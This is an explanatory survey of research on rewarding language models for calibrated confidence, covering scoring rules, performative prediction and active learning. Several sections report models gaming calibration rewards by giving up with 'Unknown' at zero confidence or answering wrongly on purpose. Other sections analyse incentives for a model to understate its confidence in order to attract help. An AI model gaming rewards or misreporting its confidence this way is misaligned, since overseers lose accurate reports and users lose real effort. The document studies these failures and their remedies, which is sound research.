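A proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Their first test used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) pushed predictions to the allowed minimum of 1% when the true rate was below 50% and to the allowed maximum of 99% when it was above. In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether altering a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with three other algorithms, although all four models were about equally accurate.

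One of the alternatives was the same algorithm without the step that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so that step caused the overconfidence. Suppose, for example, that an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's two samples predict 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction scores better by 0.12, and if it doesn't, worse by 0.69. On average, the correct 80% prediction scores better by 0.04. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 in either case, so the rare, large penalty for overconfidence becomes the same size as the frequent, small gain. The 90% prediction now gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average, and the correct one gets −0.6. Bereket and Leskovec also found that the bias grows as the policy becomes more overconfident. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both leave the division out.

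### A wrong answer with zero confidence

The second term in the Brier formula, p(1 − p), depends on which answer the model gives, though not on the confidence it states. The term is 0.21 for an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect Brier score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model already trained for accuracy and training it further with the Brier score as the only reward. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. They prevented this collapse by limiting the updates to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, so that the reward could no longer change the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

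Their main method keeps a single reward for the whole response but adds a payment for correctness:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence, and a wrong answer earns 0 at zero confidence and −1 at full confidence. The expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The best report is still q = p, and it leaves p², which grows with the chance of being right. An honest attempt at p = 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while nonsense earns 0.

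The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there | Brier score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
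| Correctness, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model used the whole range of confidence, and its higher numbers went with more right answers, so the improvement did not come only from uniformly lower numbers. The prompt also told the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number. This helped a little, as the calibration error was 0.09 without the discussion. A model trained for correctness alone and then told to discuss its uncertainty still had an error of 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

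### Three conditions for a reward that effort cannot lower

Tan and colleagues generalize this design. They let a right answer with stated confidence c earn f(c) and a wrong one earn g(c), and they use the name *confidence reward hacking* for deliberately answering wrongly, or abstaining, in order to be well calibrated. A reward rules this out if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
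- Proper scoring: for an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is highest at c = p.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest report rises with p.

They prove that the second condition implies the first, so a designer only has to check the second and third. Rewards for calibration alone fail the third condition. When a reward fails it, a model would get a higher reward at some chance of success below its actual one, and it can always lower its chance to that level by mixing in gibberish. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time can become right 30% of the time by replacing half its answers with gibberish.

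To test the third condition, it is enough to check that a right answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. Under a proper rule, the expected reward for honest reporting changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and this difference is smallest near zero confidence because f rises and g falls.

The test is easy to apply to a family of rewards that Tan and colleagues call Brier-k, which subtract k times the Brier score from the correctness reward. Brier-1 is the reward of Damani and colleagues. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). At p = 0.3 and k = 1, this is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, so trying is better than giving up and getting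 0. At k = 2, it is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so giving up is better.

Log-1, which subtracts the logarithmic score instead, also fails the test. The next table compares the expected rewards when the model states its confidence honestly. It includes a safe reward called the Brier-log hybrid, in which f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c).

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-log hybrid | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
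|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Giving up has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50% under Brier-2, or below about 65% under Log-1. The safe rewards never favor giving up, but on hard questions the expected reward for trying is much smaller than under a plain correctness reward.

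These rewards are also closely related to the quiz with a threshold. Stating 60% confidence is equivalent to answering in every quiz whose threshold is below 60% and abstaining in the rest. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average payoff is the Brier-log hybrid. If a threshold t instead has weight 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², as in Brier-1. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting a weak form of the conditions is a mixture of such quizzes, apart from constant bonuses.

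Giving a model a fixed reward for abstaining teaches it less about calibration, because it only has to know whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. When Damani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for their own reward.

### Giving up on hard questions

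Damani and colleagues had looked for this kind of hacking, with mixed results. In a toy task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next, but could give an invalid answer instead. Under Log-1, it gave the invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward caused no collapse, and accuracy was less than three points lower than under Brier-1.

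Tan and colleagues then found the hacking on standard datasets by separating easy questions from hard ones. In their version of HotpotQA, easy questions come with both relevant passages, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither, so on the hard questions the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in percent, after training with each reward. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems.

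| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 42.4 | 67.4 |
| Brier-1 (safe) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| Brier-log hybrid (safe) | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 26.4 | 66.8 |
| Brier-2 (hackable) | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| Log-1 (hackable) | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 63.4 |

Under Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, as expected if it gives up where its chances are poor. By the end of training, its responses under hackable rewards included "Unknown" with confidence 0. On DeepMath it gave up almost entirely, and its calibration error was 0.005. A confidence of 0 is perfectly accurate for the answer "Unknown", so the model hacks the reward without misreporting its confidence.

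The theory predicts that a model trained under Brier-2 will also give up on the hardest third of BigMath, where the correctness-only model was right 32% of the time, but accuracy there held at 32%. Brier-2 did harm only on the two datasets where the correctness-only model averaged below 50%. This might mean that a model responds to a dataset's average difficulty before it learns to tell hard questions from easy ones. But four datasets are too few to establish that, and the model got only 25% right at the start of its BigMath training, when giving up would have earned more reward. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs.

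The safe rewards mostly kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level. So did a logarithmic reward with about a fifth of the weight, which can be hacked only at confidences too low for the grading program to register. The exception was the Brier-log hybrid, which lost 16 points on DeepMath, possibly because it rewards trying so little. At a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under Brier-1 and 0.30 under correctness alone. The conditions guarantee that trying is the best policy, but not that the incentive is strong enough for training to find that policy.

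These results all come from small models. Tan and colleagues ran the full comparison on a model with 3 billion parameters and partial ones on two others with about 2 and 4 billion, with largely similar results. Damani and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit a calibration-only reward by answering wrongly on purpose, but neither group tested this on larger models.

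### A similar drift with an internal signal

A model can reach the same outcome without stating a numerical confidence. In *ConfClip*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight the correctness reward by an internal confidence signal s, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The reward is s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one. They intended this to favor sound reasoning over lucky guesses and to penalize confident errors most. Without a further safeguard, a run on Qwen2.5 collapsed within a few steps, producing only wrong answers with confidence several orders of magnitude below normal.

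They blame the comparison within each group of answers. Suppose that, of eight answers to a hard question, one is right with s = 0.5, three are wrong with s = 0.1 and four are wrong with s = 0.9. The average reward is −0.425. The right answer has an advantage of 0.925, while each wrong answer with s = 0.1 has an advantage of 0.325, for a total of 0.975. The update therefore pushes harder toward the low-confidence wrong answers than toward the right one.

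The reward formula creates the same incentive even without the group comparison. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is (2p − 1)s. When p is below 50%, this is negative, so the model does best with s close to zero. The break-even point of 50% is the same as under Brier-2.

To fix this, ConfClip limits the reward to between 0.8 and 1 for right answers and between −1 and −0.8 for wrong ones. In the example, the hesitant wrong answers then have an advantage of −0.15 and the right answer has one of 1.45. Training with this limit was stable, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.3% on MATH, compared with 63.1% with an ordinary correctness reward. The limit works by making confidence matter much less than correctness, as lowering k does in the Brier family.

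### Rewarding a model for predicting its own performance

A model can also learn to match its stated confidence to the consistency of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Google, calls a stated confidence *faithful* if it agrees with how consistently the model gives the same answer across repeated samples. This differs from calibration, because a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times is faithful if it states 100% confidence. The study's reward therefore includes terms for correctness and calibration alongside the main term for faithfulness.

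In training, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its answer. A program measures the share of sentences, F, whose confidence is close to the agreement between samples. The model then has to predict that share, and the program computes

Z = 1 − (predicted share − F)².

If four of five sentences are faithful and the model predicts 0.5, Z is 1 − (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.91. When an answer's faithfulness is above the group average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, which is 1.91 in this example. Other answers keep their ordinary advantage.

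The restriction to above-average answers matters because Z has the same loophole as the Brier score. If Z were a separate reward, a model could earn it by stating unfaithful confidences everywhere and predicting a share of 0. As a multiplier on above-average answers, Z can only strengthen a push toward faithfulness.

Liu and colleagues score faithfulness from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward, and to 0.84 with the multiplier. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.54 to 0.51 with the ordinary method but rose to 0.83 with the multiplier. The reported gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, which the ordinary method failed to improve. The gain on Llama was about 9%. Neither model ended up less accurate than it started.

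The policy produces both the stated confidence and the samples it is compared with, so training could also improve the match by making the samples agree more, as majority-vote training does. The match was about equally good where samples disagreed and where they agreed, which is some evidence that the models learned to report disagreement instead of just removing it.

### Whether the calibration holds on new kinds of question

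Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, so the evidence on transfer comes mainly from Damani and colleagues. Their model trained on HotpotQA stayed partly calibrated on other datasets, including ones on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its calibration error on those datasets was 0.21, less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness, but seven times its error on HotpotQA. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, had errors of 0.20 and 0.17 on the other datasets.

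A model that states 50% confidence in every answer has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any dataset. The HotpotQA model beat this on unfamiliar questions, with 0.21. A model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics with the same reward scored 0.28 on other kinds of question, which is worse than a constant 50% but much better than the 0.49 of its counterpart trained only for correctness. When the HotpotQA model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question in different samples, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, even though at most one answer could be right.

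Faithfulness transferred better. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 2,000 general-knowledge questions and tested them on ten datasets, including long mathematical reasoning. Both models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on every dataset. This may be because faithfulness depends only on how much a model's answers vary, which is a fact about the model whatever the subject. Accuracy also depends on how often the model's consistent answers are correct in that subject, which it cannot fully learn from training on another.

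## Why honest reports can stop paying when they change what happens next

A proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best report only if the report cannot change that probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules simply adopts it. The assumption fails whenever a training program uses the model's stated confidence to select training data, help or computation. For example, a question the model marks as doubtful may get more computation, which makes a right answer more likely.

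In machine learning, a *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to "performative utterance", a term from the philosophy of language. One of the paper's examples is credit scoring, where customers change their finances to suit the model that predicts whether they will repay.

### A report of 40% that brings help

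Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on its own. Before answering, it states a confidence q. If q is 0.4 or less, a program provides help that raises that chance to 90%. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score, as in the work of Damani and colleagues. Its expected value is p² − (q − p)², where p is the actual chance of a correct answer.

| Stated confidence | Help | Chance of success | Expected reward |
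|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 50% | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 |
| 50% | No | 50% | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| 40% | Yes | 90% | 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 |

A report of 50% is *self-consistent*, meaning that if the model reports 50%, the chance is 50%. No other report is, since any report above 40% leaves the chance at 50% and any report of 40% or lower raises it to 90%. Yet reporting 40% scores more than twice as high as reporting 50%, despite being wrong by 50 percentage points.

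The gain comes entirely from the reward for correctness, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on average, while the Brier penalty grows from 0.25 to 0.34. If help always raises the chance of success to 90%, claiming 40% is the best policy on every question where the unaided chance is below about 75% (the square root of 0.56). The model would then state 40% both for a question it nearly always gets wrong and for one it usually gets right, so its reports would no longer show which question needed help.

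### Why the self-consistent report is rarely the best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider an expert, human or machine, that knows how each possible report would change the outcome and picks the report with the highest expected score. They count a report as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the expert believes after making it. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one report is self-consistent but another scores higher. They also prove that if the outcome responds smoothly to the report, and the response is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports of 0 or 100%.

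A small misreport reduces accuracy very little but can change the outcome noticeably. Under the Brier score, a misreport of one percentage point worsens the expected score by 0.0001. Halving the misreport cuts this loss to a quarter but reduces the effect on the outcome only by half. For a small enough misreport, the effect on the outcome therefore outweighs the loss of accuracy, and the expert gains by misreporting in whichever direction makes the outcome more favorable.

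A smoother version of the help example shows this. Suppose the program gives help with probability 1 − q, so that the chance of success is 0.9 − 0.4q. The self-consistent report is then about 64%, with an expected reward of 0.41. But the expected reward for reporting q is 1.8q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. The model does best by reporting 50%, even though it will be right 70% of the time with the help this report brings.

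The problem remains even without a separate reward for correctness, because a proper scoring rule by itself gives a higher expected score when the outcome is easier to predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses events whose probability moves part of the way toward the forecast, as inflation might. If the original probability is 70% and it moves a fifth of the way, the report with the best expected Brier score is 76.7%, and the true probability becomes 71.3%. Chan proves that every strictly proper rule rewards some misreport in this model unless the original probability is 50% (or already 0 or 100%). In a second model, extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, for example because supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home, so forecasters have an incentive to understate how predictable the event is.

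An expert that gives only self-consistent reports, meaning forecasts that are accurate once published, may still have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the AI has a reason to avoid 60% but none to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

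### How far off the report can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the report influences the outcome and on the shape of the scoring rule. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest expert when the true probability is q and the report has no influence. Let a be the rate at which the actual probability changes with the report. For a report between 0 and 1 to be the best one, it must satisfy

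report − actual probability = a × G′(q)/G″(q),

where G′ is the slope of G and G″ its curvature. For correctness minus the Brier score, G(q) = q², so the ratio is q. In the smooth help example, a is −0.4 and q is 0.5, which gives an error of −0.2, the difference between 50% and 70%. For the Brier score alone, the ratio is q − 0.5, so the error can never exceed half the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any number of outcomes.

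They also ran simulations with the Brier score. With two outcomes, the error reached the theoretical limit for influences up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the reported probabilities, treated as points in space, were on average 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent report. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in these toy settings.

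A designer can make the formula's ratio of slope to curvature as small as desired by choosing an exponential function, e^(Kq), for G′. The ratio is then 1/K everywhere. With an influence of at most 0.4, K = 40 keeps the error within one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules to prove that, when there are two outcomes and the influence has a known limit, some scoring rule brings the best report as close to the actual probability as the designer likes.

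But the penalty for misreporting then becomes very uneven. With K = 40, the same small misreport lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2, so a model trained this way might learn to predict well in one region and hardly at all in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule offers the guarantee. Some error remains, and when the influence is small, the error is at least proportional to it.

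A model's confidence in an answer falls under the two-outcome case, because the answer is either right or wrong. The repair still fails for the original help example, because it requires a limit on how sharply the chance of success can change with the report. With a hard threshold at 40%, lowering the report from 40.1% to 40% raises the chance of success by 40 points. A designer would first have to replace the threshold with a gradual rule, such as giving help with probability 1 − q.

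Chan considers penalizing misreports after an audit instead. In the example with an original probability of 70%, an audit whose expected penalty equals the squared misreport lowers the best report from 76.7% to 72.5%. Raising the penalty brings it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes 70% optimal. A flat payment combined with an audit does make honesty optimal, provided that an honest report has the lowest chance of failing the audit. This requires the auditor to have some independent information about the true probability. Chan leaves open how one would impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

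### A separate forecast for each action

The help example has another problem when the model's chance of success without help is, say, 30%. Any report of 40% or less brings help and raises the chance to 90%, while any higher report leaves it at 30%. No report matches the chance it produces, so the model cannot be honest even if it tries. Boeken and colleagues discuss the same problem with a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low.

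They propose asking for one forecast per action. The model would forecast 30% without help and 90% with help. Both forecasts can be correct whether or not the program then decides to help, as long as the report affects the outcome only through that decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables influence which, we can guarantee that a correct forecast exists if and only if this condition holds.

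Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not get the best score, as an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010) shows. A decision maker has to choose between action A, which has a 50% chance of leading to the desired outcome, and action B, which has a 25% chance. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, since nobody sees what the other action would have done. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance but is honest about B, the decision maker chooses B, the expected penalty falls to 0.19, and the false forecast for A is never tested.

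Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no general solution with a single forecaster. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that the decision maker always takes the preferred action and that the forecaster has no reason to misreport.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, restore the incentive to report honestly by giving up the guarantee that the decision maker takes the preferred action. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the action with the higher forecast gets a probability of 95% and the other gets 5%. The program multiplies the score by 1/0.95 if it takes the first action and by 20 if it takes the second. These factors cancel the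 probabilities, so the expected penalty is the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, whichever action is favored. That sum is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 for honest forecasts and 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 with the lie about A.

Chen and colleagues prove that keeping reports honest in a market of forecasters requires giving every action some chance of being chosen, and that the same is almost always true with a single forecaster. The decision maker must therefore sometimes take an action that everybody knows to be bad. The chance of taking it can be very small, but a chance of one in a thousand means multiplying some scores by a thousand. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, and that training with tiny probabilities takes enormous amounts of data.

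These objections have less force for a help threshold, because withholding help on a practice question does little harm. A training program could reverse the help decision at random in 5% of cases and ask the model for its confidence both with and without help. It would then have to divide the whole reward by the probability of what happened, whether the model got help or not. In the example with unaided and aided chances of 50% and 90%, the average reward for honest reports is then 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, however often the model gets help. Dividing only the Brier part would preserve the incentive to attract help, because the reward for correctness would be unchanged.

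Boeken and colleagues propose another way to score forecasts, which removes the reward for predictability. A forecaster who steers toward easy cases reduces the second term of the expected Brier penalty, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). If the program can observe several outcomes under the same conditions, it can estimate the first term alone, as

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the share of successes in n trials. For example, if the model states 50% and is right in seven of ten trials, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.023 = 0.017. The subtraction corrects for chance variation in p̂. An honest forecaster has an expected penalty of zero in easy and hard cases alike. But if this penalty replaced the Brier score in the help example, claiming 40% would still earn 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, against 0.5 for the honest report. The change makes the accuracy part of the reward neutral, while the payment for correctness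 still favors getting help.

A decision maker can also ask for a recommendation instead of a forecast. Chen and colleagues suggest paying an expert a share of the profit, so that the expert gains by recommending the most profitable action. This works if the decision maker's preferences have a certain mathematical form, which they always do for someone who maximizes expected value. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for an accurate forecast, small enough that it never outweighs the difference in value between two actions. Both methods require the decision maker to say how much each outcome is worth. This is feasible in the help example, since the program could deduct a fixed amount from the model's reward each time it asks for help. If help raises the chance of success by 0.4 and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the model gains by asking whenever the deduction is below 0.4, and it does not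 have to understate its confidence to get help.

### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson overcomes Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the others' average score. A forecaster that steers the decision toward an easier case raises everyone's score equally, so its reward doesn't change.

In the example with actions A and B, suppose one forecaster is honest and the other claims that A has a 20% chance. An *optimistic* decision maker, who uses the more favorable forecast for each action, still sees 50% for A and chooses it. The lying forecaster's penalty is then 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the liar finishes 0.09 behind. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports, the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasters report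 its chances honestly. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only such zero-sum rules achieve this. Small lies about the other actions may go unpenalized, although honesty about them doesn't hurt a forecaster's score.

The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relax this assumption somewhat, in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training procedure was designed to account for how a prediction would change the decision. Without the zero-sum score, predictions for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy kept improving. The zero-sum score worked even when both forecasters were copies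 of one network with different parts switched off at random so that their predictions differed. It also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than training on outcomes the model could not influence.

If the program applied the subtraction to a model's confidence in its own answer, it would also cancel the reward for correctness, because both forecasters would be judging the same answer. The program would then need a separate reward for the answer, which could again make help attractive.

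### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

These results describe the highest-scoring report, but a learning algorithm may never find it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three conditions. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behavior. An incentive can be present but hidden from the learner, or revealed but not pursued, for instance because training was too short.

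Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive it can detect. In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each number is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A learner fails the test if it makes this biased prediction, which adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but reduces the error later.

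Ordinary gradient descent passed because each update depends only on the current error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this procedure often failed. A learner that happened to make biased predictions had lower errors later, so the procedure copied it. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because selection happened more often.

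In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. The designers set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. A basic policy-gradient method did, but Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that follows each action, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then credited the current action with a benefit that came from the earlier one. An algorithm can therefore learn to follow a long-term incentive without planning ahead.

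Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from any investment. In both tests, swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to its level without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which the articles shown to users change their interests and affect who keeps using the service. Population-based training improved the predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, it caused additional change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners did not respond to the incentive. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation, and they conclude that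 other remedies are needed.

### Which training methods would find the help incentive

Whether a learner finds the incentive in the help example depends on how the program trains the stated confidence. The program might repeatedly adjust the report to match the success rate it has just observed, treating that rate as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this retraining leads to self-consistent reports, as does gradient descent that also treats the rate as fixed. In the smooth version of the example, a report of 50% produces a success rate of 70%. The next reports are 70%, 62% and 65%, and they settle at about 64%. The reports move away from 50%, even though it would earn a higher reward, because the procedure doesn't search for the report with the highest reward.

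Under this kind of training, with the hard threshold and an unaided chance of 30%, the reports alternate between 30% and 90% forever. Even where they settle, an error in one round affects the data for the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study this in several systems, including a language-model router whose choices determine which responses it later learns from. They found that standard confidence regions, which ignore errors inherited from earlier rounds, can contain training's settling point much less often than they should. These errors can arise without any incentive to misreport, and they resemble a signal wearing out more than one being exploited.

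Reinforcement learning on the combined reward is different, because the help arrives before the program computes the reward. If some sampled responses state 50% and others 40%, those stating 40% average a reward of 0.56 and the rest 0.25. An ordinary update then makes the lower report more frequent. This happens within a single question, so even one-step reinforcement learning exposes the model to the incentive. The model might still not learn to lower its reports. If it always states 90%, it never receives help, so the updates have no helped responses to reinforce.

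The benefit can also come later. For example, a low report might place a question in the next round's training set, so the model improves only after the report has been rewarded. Updates based on the immediate reward normally don't teach the model to seek this later benefit, although the Q-learning result shows that they can. Reinforcement learning over several steps rewards the model for seeking it if the later improvement counts toward the earlier report's reward.

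Selection among training runs can reveal the incentive even if no single update responds to it. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best test results may favor one whose reports happened to bring in more useful data. This is a weaker form of population-based training because developers compare fewer runs, less often, and both differences reduced the number of failures in Krueger and colleagues' tests. A version of context swapping for this setting would train each model on examples selected by another model's reports. Context swapping worked poorly in the recommender simulation, which is a reason to test this version before relying on it.

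Hudson lists other ways this can happen. A model might run its own search and choose among predictions by their expected score. It might also learn from historical data that it could not influence, then generalize in an unintended way once its predictions do have influence. Training methods that hide the incentive do not protect against these cases, because the search or the generalization happens inside the trained model.

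### What is known about language models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains a language model whose stated confidence decides whether it gets help. The closest results cover only part of this question. Tan and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to withhold guesses when this raises its reward, but the model's report did not affect what happened next. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent that benefits from being given tasks inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when this is certain to lower their score. Frequent requests for help are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to benefit from them.

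To test whether a model lowers its reported confidence to get help, an experiment would need to compare two training runs that provide the same amount of help, one based on the model's reports and the other at random. It would also need to measure how often each model answers the same questions correctly without help. If reported confidence fell to just below the threshold for getting help only in the run where reports determined help, while unaided accuracy stayed the same, the model would be pursuing the incentive, which would be reward hacking. To show that the model was also misreporting, the experiment would need an independent measure of its confidence that stayed at, for example, 50% while the reported number fell to 40%.

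## Letting uncertainty choose the training examples

Labels are often the most expensive part of a training set. A radiologist may have to read every scan, for example, and many of those readings only confirm what the model would have predicted. *Active learning* tries to save money by labeling only the examples the model is uncertain about. The model's uncertainty therefore determines which examples it trains on, and that training changes its uncertainty. Unlike the help threshold in the previous section, ordinary active learning does not reward the model for its uncertainty estimate.

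### Train, score, label, retrain

A developer trains a model on a small labelled *seed set*, then uses a program to score every example in a large unlabelled *pool* by how uncertain the model is about it. People label the highest-scoring examples, and the developer adds them to the training set and retrains the model. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The method is worth using only if it reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than a random sample would need.

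*Entropy* sampling picks the examples for which the model's prediction has the highest entropy. *Margin* sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two most probable answers. The two rules can pick different examples. Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% on one example, and 40%, 30% and 30% on another. Entropy sampling would pick the second example, which has the higher entropy (1.57 bits versus 1.23), while margin sampling would pick the first, which has the smaller gap (5 points versus 10).

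Neither score separates noise from ignorance. *BALD*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, tries to do this by scoring examples on ensemble disagreement. Statisticians call this score the *mutual information* between the label and the model's parameters, because it measures how much the label is expected to reveal about which parameters are right. To avoid training several networks, developers often run one network several times with different parts switched off at random. Suppose two such runs give the following probabilities of "yes".

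| Picture and question | Probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin in the air: will it land heads up? | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar bird: is it a hawk? | 90%, 40% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
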